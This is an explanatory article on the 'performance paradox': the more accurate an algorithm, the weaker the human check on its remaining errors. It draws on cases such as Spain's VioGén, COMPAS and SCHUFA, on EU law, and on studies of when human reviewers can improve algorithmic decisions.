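# The performance paradox in algorithmic decision-making, and the automation and accountability biases of human supervisors

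## What is the performance paradox?

The performance paradox is that the better an algorithm performs, the stronger the case for using it and the weaker the human check on the errors it still makes. An algorithm here is any computer system that produces a prediction, recommendation or decision about a case, from a simple formula to a large AI model. The European Union's data protection supervisor takes an equally broad view in its paper on human oversight, and includes systems that only follow predefined rules (EDPS, 2025). Organisations usually justify an algorithm by its predictive accuracy, which is how often its outputs prove right on test cases. They then appoint a human supervisor, who checks the outputs and may change them. Departing from an output is called an override.

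Spanish police have worked under such an arrangement since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer enters her answers to a questionnaire into an algorithm, VioGén, which rates her risk as negligible, low, medium or higher. The rating guides how much protection she gets, and the officer may overrule it. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's case as low risk. The police accepted the rating, and Hemid went home with no further protection. Her husband was released from custody the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024).

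An officer who accepts a low rating will usually see nothing go wrong. Interior Ministry figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the same investigation, show that about 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low one reported further harm, although others may have suffered harm without reporting it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), which criticises VioGén in other respects, says it has "reasonable performance indexes". Yet current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, and a judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the victims had a negligible or low score.

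Spain trains its police officers to overrule the algorithm's score when the evidence calls for it, but officials told the New York Times that officers accept the score about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that an earlier report by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, gave the same figure based on limited data.

The 95% acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that officers rubber-stamp the scores. If an algorithm is right nine times in ten, a perfect supervisor will also accept nine outputs in ten. A low score means only that harm is unlikely, and some women whose risk really was low will still be harmed, so not every one of these deaths was an error that a careful officer could have caught. Judging the officers' supervision requires knowing which scores they changed and whether those were the wrong ones. The criminologist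 Juan José Medina told the BBC that nobody has done the studies that would show how police and courts use the tool (BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

### The paradox in three steps

An organisation adopts an algorithm after tests show that it is accurate, perhaps more accurate than the organisation's own staff. The algorithm still makes some errors, so the organisation adds a person to catch them, often because the law requires it. That person sees a long run of correct outputs, comes to rely on them, and encounters errors too rarely to practise recognising them.

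If a supervisor handles 20 cases a day and the algorithm is right 90% of the time, two outputs a day are wrong on average. At 99%, the average falls to one wrong output every five working days, and it looks like all the others. If the organisation chose the algorithm because it is more accurate than the staff, the algorithm will also be right more often than the supervisor when they disagree on a yes-or-no decision. A sensible supervisor therefore has a reason to defer to it even without any bias.

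A more accurate algorithm can give better results overall even when its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. The detection rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that the supervisor replaces with the right answer, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the supervisor replaces with a wrong one. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and the false override rate is zero. If the algorithm is 90% accurate and the detection rate is 50%, 50 errors remain. If the algorithm is 99% accurate and the supervisor catches nothing, 10 remain. The people affected are better off on average in the second case, even though the human check has stopped working. The paradox is about that check, and it becomes a practical problem when an organisation, a court or a legislature relies on the check to correct the remaining errors.

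### Where the phrase comes from

The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who directs law and digital studies at the French engineering school Télécom Paris, uses the phrase in this sense. He wrote his habilitation thesis (the qualification to direct research at a French university), *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques* (2022), on the demand for a "human in the loop", and gave a talk under the same title in March 2023. According to Télécom Paris' English summary of the talk, *Human–where–in the loop?*, organisations deploy an algorithm because of its high "predictive score", and that same score can produce automation and accountability biases in the person who has to check it. "Predictive score" here means the algorithm's accuracy, not the risk score given to one person's case.

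The slides of the talk, Maxwell (2023), in *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques*, list six obstacles to effective human control:

- access to additional information
- the performance paradox
- automation bias, under which he puts complacency and boredom, cognitive limits, and time pressure
- accountability bias (*biais de responsabilité*)
- confusion of tasks
- explainability, which he describes as double-edged

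The slides list these obstacles without defining them. They present the paradox as a separate obstacle alongside the two biases, whereas the summary presents it as their cause. The causal version is the stronger claim, and researchers can test it by checking whether supervisors rely more on an algorithm as its accuracy increases.

French readers may meet the same phrase with another meaning. LaborIA, a French institute that studies AI at work, uses "paradoxe de la performance" for the situation where the better the results are, the less the worker gains, because the credit goes to the tool. Soizic Pénicaud quotes this in a guide for French local authorities, Intercommunalités de France's *Points d'attention pour une IA responsable* (2025), alongside Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", the position of an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. LaborIA's paradox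 is about recognition and would hold even if the algorithm never made a mistake, whereas Maxwell's depends on the algorithm making mistakes, because it concerns who will notice them.

### What the human is there to do

Maxwell distinguishes three purposes of human control. One is to detect errors, which covers random mistakes, bias and discrimination, and also the question of whether the algorithm still predicts as well as it should. Another is a fair procedure: human dignity, judgement by a fellow human being, the chance to take part in the decision. The remaining purpose is to fix responsibility, so that somebody can justify the decision and answer for it. (His recommendations start from keeping these purposes apart.)

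Other scholars categorise the roles of human oversight differently, but they and Maxwell all include error correction. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, split the corrective role into correcting errors, correcting for the situation and correcting bias, and add roles that Maxwell omits or combines, including resilience and justification. Corrêa (2025), in *Better together*, finds claims in the literature on European AI law that oversight reduces bias and error and gives a natural person responsibility.

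The performance paradox mainly concerns human supervision as a way to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Supervision also has benefits that don't depend on how many mistakes the human finds. A woman who asks a judge for a restraining order benefits from being heard by a person, even if the judge agrees with the algorithm's score. A court can also question the official who signed a decision, whether or not that official noticed any mistakes.

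The separation is not complete, though. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. According to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, bank employees formally decided on each loan but relied on the score so systematically that the court treated the score itself as a fully automated decision. An employee who always follows the score also gives the applicant little real hearing.

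### Two biases, and their opposite

Maxwell sets three conditions for effective control. The supervisor must know how the algorithm works and what its limits are, think each case through in context, and have the authority and practical means to change the decision. The Spanish officers have the authority and some training. It is unclear whether they think each case through, which is the condition that automation bias undermines.

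Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as over-reliance on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output "even in the face of contradictory information". A supervisor may stop searching and so never find information that would have exposed an error, or may find it and follow the output anyway.

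A lawsuit in Kentucky, for example, accuses a detective in the city of Florence of relying solely on a face recognition match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraud suspect, although the detective's department treats a match only as a lead to investigate. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Outsiders can't tell whether a detective in such a case trusted the match too much or was simply in a hurry, which is one reason the evidence on automation bias comes largely from experiments.

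Accountability bias is the tendency to follow the algorithm because departing from it exposes the supervisor to more blame, liability or paperwork than following it. Intercommunalités de France gives the example of an agency whose staff must write a justification when they reject an output but not when they accept it, and cites Maxwell's thesis for the idea that the liability regime can induce biases. Barot describes a similar pressure. If people attribute responsibility for a decision to the algorithm, a human who diverges from it takes on that responsibility, which may deter them from diverging.

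Both biases can lead a supervisor to approve the same output, but they differ in what the supervisor believes. Under automation bias, the supervisor thinks the output is right or has not considered whether it is. Under accountability bias, the supervisor may be fairly sure that it is wrong and approve it anyway. Training people to spot errors might therefore help with automation bias but would do little for accountability bias. Depending on the rules in force, a supervisor can also risk blame by following the output. In the Kentucky case, the judge refused to dismiss the suit and held that the detective does not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, the doctrine that shields American officials from personal liability.

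Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject an algorithm's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Barot describes 2015 forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human predictions instead, even when the humans' error rate was up to twice as high. This complicates the paradox, because a supervisor who distrusts the algorithm will not approve its errors without scrutiny, but will also reject many correct outputs, which raises the false override rate. Algorithm aversion also seems to grow when people see mistakes, and a very accurate algorithm makes few of them.

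### Checking one case and checking the whole system

The supervisor discussed so far reviews one case at a time, which Maxwell calls individual control. This review can take place before the decision, or afterwards when the person concerned contests it. Maxwell distinguishes three forms of review before the decision: a "tribunal" approach, a check that draws on other information, and a check that relies only on the algorithm's own data. The last looks the least promising, because the supervisor is trying to outperform the algorithm with the same data. A supervisor with other evidence has some basis for disagreeing. One Spanish judge told the BBC that VioGén is only one element in her assessment of the danger, and that she sometimes orders protection for women with a negligible or low rating.

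System control means overseeing the algorithm as a whole. In Maxwell's scheme it includes choosing the parameters and their weights at the design stage, testing and auditing regularly, and monitoring the running system with the power to stop it. An auditor who reviews 10,000 past cases from a 99% accurate algorithm has about 100 errors to compare, and may find that they have something in common. A supervisor who handles 20 cases a day sees such an error about once a week, and may not recognise it as one. The Interior Ministry's harm figures and the judicial review of the 98 killings are system-level checks. Although they came too late to help the women in the sample, they exposed a weakness in the low ratings that no officer could have seen from one interview.

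*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-off using three positions a human can take. A human in the loop approves each decision. This is the strongest and slowest form of control, and it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, which requires vigilance that fades. A human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so learns late about harm to individuals. According to the same work, it is impossible to approve every action of AI agents that carry out long tasks in many steps.

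### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of this reasoning is older than machine learning. "Ironies of Automation", published in *Automatica* in 1983 by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined the operators of automated industrial processes. She argued that designers automate most of the work and leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, plus the tiring job of monitoring the rest. Operators lose skill without daily practice, yet the rare moments when they must step in demand the most skill. They therefore need more training than their predecessors did. Bainbridge also recognized the problem that Maxwell's phrase describes, which is that designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working.

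In at least one respect, the officer with a risk score is worse off than the plant operator she described. When a plant goes wrong, there is usually a visible sign, such as falling pressure or a spoiled batch, and the operator can learn from it. Many errors about people leave no such sign. If a bank turns down a borrower who would have repaid, the loan is never made, and the employee who accepted the score never finds out it was a mistake.

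## Why does high accuracy lead to deployment with a human checker attached?

Psychologists were comparing formulas with expert judgement decades before police forces and banks used risk scores. The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the question in a 1954 book and later returned to it with William Grove. In what they call the clinical method, a person considers the facts of a case, perhaps discussing them with others, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure turns the facts into a prediction. Their paper *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 studies that compared the two methods, and concluded that the mechanical method is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

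*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, estimated that mechanical predictions of human health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even this modest advantage can make a formula attractive to an organisation with thousands of cases to decide, because a formula is also cheap to run and gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts.

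People seem to do worse than algorithms mainly at combining information. They are good at collecting it, for instance by noticing in an interview that someone is frightened. That is one more reason to doubt a human check that relies only on the algorithm's data.

More recent evidence from criminal justice also favours algorithms, although it compares them with laypeople. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked people recruited online to estimate how likely real offenders were to be arrested again, and compared their answers with the LSI-R, a tool that scores factors such as criminal history, employment and substance use. In data from one south-western American state, 9% of the offenders returned to custody. When participants read detailed descriptions, the half of the offenders they rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned,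 where guessing would give 50%. The LSI-R's riskiest half included 74%, and the riskiest half picked by a statistical model the researchers built included 80%. This is a good argument for using the tool in a probation service that can closely supervise only half its caseload.

Even Ben Green, a critic of how governments use algorithms, accepts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that there is evidence of algorithms predicting more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He adds that many of the algorithms in use have had high error rates.

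### What a 95% accuracy figure hides

Suppose a welfare agency uses an algorithm to decide 100,000 claims a year, and tests put its accuracy at 95%. If it does as well in use, 5,000 claimants a year will still get a wrong decision, and the 95% doesn't show who they are. Say that 20,000 of the claimants were born abroad, and that the algorithm copes badly with foreign employment records. The errors could then fall like this:

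| Claimants | Cases | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 80,000 | 1,000 | 98.75% |
| Born abroad | 20,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95% |

A claimant born abroad is 16 times as likely to get a wrong decision, and the agency can truthfully advertise 95%.

A tool can also make different kinds of error for different groups. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it wrongly rated white defendants as low risk almost twice as often as Black defendants.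 An accuracy figure can't reveal this pattern, because it counts a false alarm and a missed reoffender as one error each.

Accuracy is especially uninformative when the outcome is rare. In one of the datasets that Lin and colleagues used, police rearrested 11% of 1,000 defendants for a violent crime. COMPAS predicted correctly 89% of the time. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime is equally accurate, but it misses all 110 of the people a court would most want to know about. The researchers therefore also measured how well each method ranks people, by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a risk score at least as high as that of a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

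Even with a complete set of such figures, the welfare agency's supervisor would not know which of today's decisions are wrong. At 95% accuracy, about one output in 20 is wrong, and that rate applies equally to every file on her desk. If she reversed 5,000 yes-or-no decisions at random, she would correct about 250 errors and overturn about 4,750 right decisions, leaving 9,500 errors instead of 5,000. If she knew about the problem with foreign records, she would know where to look, but four out of five decisions in that group are still right, so reversing all of them would correct 4,000 errors and create 16,000.

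A case's risk score can help a supervisor a little in spotting wrong predictions. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of people with a score of 60% reoffend, then a prediction based on a score of 55% is more likely to be wrong than one based on 95%. The supervisor could spend more time on the uncertain cases. But when a score rests on a mistyped date or leaves out a recent threat, it may still be close to 0% or 100%, and she needs information from outside the algorithm to notice the error.

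### Do the algorithms in use perform well?

The performance paradox starts from an algorithm that performs well, and COMPAS is a doubtful example. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College gave each of 400 online participants 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and pooling their answers about each defendant raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) also reports that a defendant's age and number of prior convictions may be enough to match COMPAS, which uses over 100 pieces of information. Courts had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders since 1998.

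Because a judge decides alone and the 67% is a group's accuracy, the fairer comparison is with the individual participants. COMPAS was about three percentage points more accurate than they were. The experiment also made their task easier than a judge's. Each description listed only five risk factors, all among the most predictive, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

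Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without this feedback. On the original kind of data, they nearly matched Dressel and Farid's result. Participants were 64% accurate with feedback and 62% without, compared with 65% for COMPAS. On violent crime, participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without, compared with 89% for COMPAS. Participants overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly stated how rare rearrest was. In most courts and probation offices, staff learn the outcome late or never, so the condition without feedback is closer to their work. Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested these results, but that both sides agreed that neither people nor algorithms come close to perfect prediction.

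The later study weakens the claim that COMPAS is no better than an untrained person, but 65% is still not high accuracy. A judge who sees 20 COMPAS predictions will see seven wrong ones on average, so if she fails to correct them, it isn't because errors are rare. She may be unable to tell which predictions are wrong.

Public agencies have also abandoned systems after deploying them. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a study for the research group Data Justice Lab, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. In 31 cases, concern inside government about whether the system did what its designers intended played a part. The systems they studied closely include Australia's "Robodebt", a welfare debt programme that ran from 2016 to 2019, and a fraud detection system that Michigan's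 unemployment agency used from 2013 to 2015.

These numbers can't give a failure rate, because the researchers looked only for cancelled systems and don't regard their list as complete. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that they classed as pre-emptive, mostly on face recognition, and a case could have several causes. Effectiveness also involves more than predictive accuracy, since a system can predict well and still fail to help anyone. The study does show that an agency's decision to deploy an algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm works.

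The study also suggests that outsiders and auditors exposed many of these systems' problems. Agencies had put 31 of the systems into use before dropping them (not necessarily the same 31). Critical or investigative media coverage contributed to 17 of these cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge to 18. The study doesn't list staff repeatedly overriding the system as a cause, although their complaints may have led to some of the internal decisions.

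If a deployed algorithm may be much worse than its reputation, the first step of the paradox should refer to believed accuracy, because an organisation needs only to believe that its algorithm is accurate to justify using it. The paradox also supposes that the supervisor's errors are then rare, but that depends on the algorithm's actual accuracy.

### Why the law adds a person

Governments want judges, teachers and social workers to treat like cases alike, which calls for rules, and to respond to each person's circumstances, which calls for discretion. These aims are hard to combine. As Green explains, an algorithm seems to offer consistency and a human supervisor seems to restore discretion, so adding a supervisor looks like a way to get both.

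EU law gives organisations a further reason to attach a human checker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

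Because of the word "solely", a lender that can't rely on any of the exceptions might try to escape the article by having an employee approve each refusal. Green argues that under a literal reading of such laws, any nominal human involvement is enough, so the laws reward organisations for adding some. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap in their guidance by calling for "meaningful" oversight and not counting rubber-stamping.

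The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), and treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right. The applicant, OQ, had been refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around the article by splitting the process in two. The applicant would then have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker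 and the bank would not know how the score was produced.

The ruling makes it harder for a bank to pass off an automated decision as an employee's, but it creates a difficulty for accurate algorithms because its test is how strongly the lender relies on the score, whether or not the score is right. Under some of the guidance that Green surveyed, decisions may likewise count as solely automated if humans agree with an algorithm too often. Yet a high agreement rate, like the Spanish officers' 95%, doesn't show whether the supervision is good or bad.

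Article 22 may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on amendments to data protection and other digital law. The EU institutions will negotiate next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing article still applies.

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the side of design. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges providers to build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable supervisors to:

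- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislature can waive this second check for police, migration, border control and asylum work if it finds the requirement disproportionate.

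Article 14 recognises the problem that the performance paradox describes, but its remedy for automation bias is to make supervisors aware of it, and it sets no detection rate that they must reach. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's emphasis on providers, because the design of the system and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias. If an employer gives its staff two minutes per case, they may defer to the system even when its interface is well designed.

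Nor does Article 14 apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. The regulation blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The dates as of December 2026 are:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
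| High-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The new duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If VioGén counts as a high-risk AI system and its design stays much the same, Spain could therefore run it for more than three more years before having to comply with the article.

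### Does a human check make bad algorithms acceptable?

Green argues that laws of this kind can do harm. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, comprising 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion over the final decision, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the term.

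He says most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They struggle to judge which outputs are wrong, and often override the right ones. He therefore argues that requiring a human check that doesn't work gives legislators and the public a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

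Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016 that judges may consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If they may not change any, there is no reason to show them to judges. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

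He also describes how officials can praise an algorithm for outperforming people and defend it by pointing to the people who check it. Austria's employment service promoted a tool for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the tool a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, the promise of a human check had helped to justify the police's face recognition system. After police arrested a Black man because of a wrong match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and said that the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

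A defender of human oversight can reply that Green compares it with the wrong alternative. An agency usually chooses between an algorithm with a supervisor and its own staff working without an algorithm. If the algorithm predicts better than the staff, people may be better off with it even when the supervisor catches few of its errors, and an oversight rule that makes the public willing to accept it does some good. Supervisors may also catch more errors than Green's summary suggests. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff see a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and Green himself cites an evaluation which found that they were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

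The legitimation claim is also harder to prove than the claim about human performance. A survey of policies can show what officials wrote, but not that they would have rejected the algorithms if nobody had offered a human check. Some research finds that people are more willing to adopt an algorithm when they are offered human oversight, which would fit Green's account. But in SCHUFA, the court used the rule about human involvement to expose a nominal check, so such rules don't always protect the organisations that rely on them.

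This reply is convincing where someone has shown that the algorithm beats the existing staff on the cases it will face. It does little to justify Detroit's face recognition system. Even where it is convincing, it justifies the algorithm by its average results and leaves the supervisor with little to do. The 4,000 claimants born abroad who get a wrong decision from the welfare agency's 95% accurate algorithm are not helped by that average, and if the agency told them that a human would catch such mistakes, they need a human who can. Green therefore wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

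## Can a reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm improve its decisions?

A supervisor who is less accurate than the algorithm can still improve its decisions, but only if she overrides it selectively. Her overrides correct some wrong outputs and spoil some right ones. An accurate algorithm produces many more right outputs than wrong ones, so overriding even a small share of the right ones can cancel the gain from correcting a large share of the wrong ones.

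### The arithmetic of overriding

Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. A final decision is right if the algorithm was right and the supervisor left its output alone, or if the algorithm was wrong and she replaced its output with the right answer. Their joint accuracy is therefore:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without a supervisor, accuracy is *a*. Her review adds (1 − *a*)*d* and subtracts *af*. It therefore helps only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), the number of right outputs for every wrong one. The table shows how quickly this threshold rises with *a*. Its last two columns assume that the algorithm handles 1,000 cases and that the supervisor catches 40% of its errors.

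| Algorithm's accuracy | *d*/*f* must exceed | Errors she corrects | Right outputs she must spoil fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 900 |
| 95% | 19 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 950 |
| 99% | 99 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 990 |

A supervisor can catch many of an algorithm's errors and still make its decisions less accurate. Suppose the algorithm is 95% accurate, and the supervisor has a detection rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5%. In 1,000 cases, she corrects on average 20 of the 50 wrong outputs but changes 47.5 of the 950 right ones to wrong ones, so errors rise from 50 to 77.5 and accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%.

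Review improves yes-or-no decisions exactly when more than half of the overrides are right, and only 30% of hers are. She accepts about 93% of the algorithm's outputs, close to the figure officials gave for the Spanish police.

The formula gives every error equal weight. If wrongly rating a woman as low risk does far more harm than wrongly rating her as high risk, a supervisor may be right to make several false high-risk ratings in order to correct one false low-risk rating. In this example, the supervisor's review would be worthwhile if each error she corrected did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as each error she made.

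A supervisor can fail by accepting the algorithm's errors or by replacing its correct outputs with wrong ones. One who accepts everything has a detection rate and a false override rate of zero, so the decisions are exactly as accurate as the algorithm's, though she fails anyone relying on her to catch errors. Accuracy falls below the algorithm's only when supervisors make more correct outputs wrong than wrong outputs correct. Telling staff to be more sceptical may raise both rates, so a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Automation bias, which the next section covers, is a major reason people accept errors.

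### How a less accurate supervisor can help

If a supervisor ignores the algorithm and always enters her own answer, the joint accuracy equals her own. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases, whether or not the algorithm is right. Her detection rate is then 80%, which looks good, but her false override rate is 20%. The ratio of the two is 4, and with a 95% accurate algorithm she needs 19. Over 1,000 cases, she makes 200 errors, while the algorithm alone would make 50.

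To do better than the algorithm, a supervisor needs information that it lacks, and has to override it only where that information matters. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 files contain a letter that settles the case but that the algorithm can't read, and the algorithm is wrong about 15 of them. If she overrides the algorithm only when a letter contradicts its output, she corrects those 15 errors and adds none, raising accuracy from 95% to 96.5%, even if she would be right only 70% of the time on her own.

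How much a reviewer can add depends on how far her information overlaps with the algorithm's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap to work out when the human alone, the AI alone or the two together decide best. The model allows for correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it draws partly on facts the person has already considered. For example, a police officer may think a man is low risk because he has no convictions, then become too confident when the algorithm gives the man a low score based partly on the same clean record.

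### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

The best field evidence that supervisors can catch errors comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Since August 2016, an algorithm there has used administrative records to compute a risk score from 1 to 20, which call workers see when they decide which reports to send for investigation. For a time, a technical fault gave the algorithm some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 reports.

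The workers did not treat all reports with the same displayed score alike, as they would have if they had simply followed the score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest that this was good judgement and not just caution. In the same score range, the county accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, and 15% of the others.

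The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a superior's approval to dismiss one. Workers still sent 57% of the reports that the tool had marked by mistake for investigation, only somewhat lower than the 66% for all marked reports. Some of the wrongly marked reports may have warranted investigation for other reasons, since the score was only one of the things workers had to consider.

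The workers were well placed to catch these errors. They knew what the caller had said, could open the correct records, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they can't say which mattered most.

This study also defined "wrong" narrowly, as a score that differed from the one the algorithm should have produced, and most of the differences were small. The workers noticed bad inputs, but they might not notice a bad prediction based on good inputs. We also can't use the study to calculate the detection rate and false override rate in the formula, because the corrected score is itself only an estimate of risk.

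### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a way to find where human judgement adds something to algorithmic predictions. The researchers take a set of algorithms that an organisation might use and sort past cases into groups within which none of the algorithms can distinguish people who had the outcome from those who didn't. They then check whether a person's predictions are related to the outcomes within each group. If they are, the person is picking up something that the algorithms miss.

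More exactly, the cases in a group are indistinguishable if the covariance between the outcome *Y* and each algorithm's prediction is no greater than a small number α, ignoring its sign. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and zero when there is no linear relation between them.) Within each group, the researchers fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's prediction *Ŷ*. They prove that the average squared error of this formula is lower than that of any algorithm in the set by at least:

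4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α

The gain depends on how well the reviewer distinguishes cases within the group, not on her overall accuracy. The formula gives her predictions no weight where they add nothing.

Alur and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists counted as correct. On average, the three radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for 148 of the patients (29.6%), and the radiologists could identify some of those patients who did not have the condition.

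The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. It is therefore possible to work out what would have happened if each radiologist had overruled the algorithms whenever they disagreed:

| Radiologist | Errors corrected (of 42) | Right answers spoiled (of 106) | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

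Even in the group where the radiologists had something to add, letting them override the algorithms would have gained almost nothing. But a hospital could use their disagreement to decide who needs another scan. When the first radiologist agreed with the algorithms, 79% of the patients had a collapsed lung, and when she disagreed, 49% did. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so a second look at the same data can be useful, although a doctor who could also examine the patient would probably add more.

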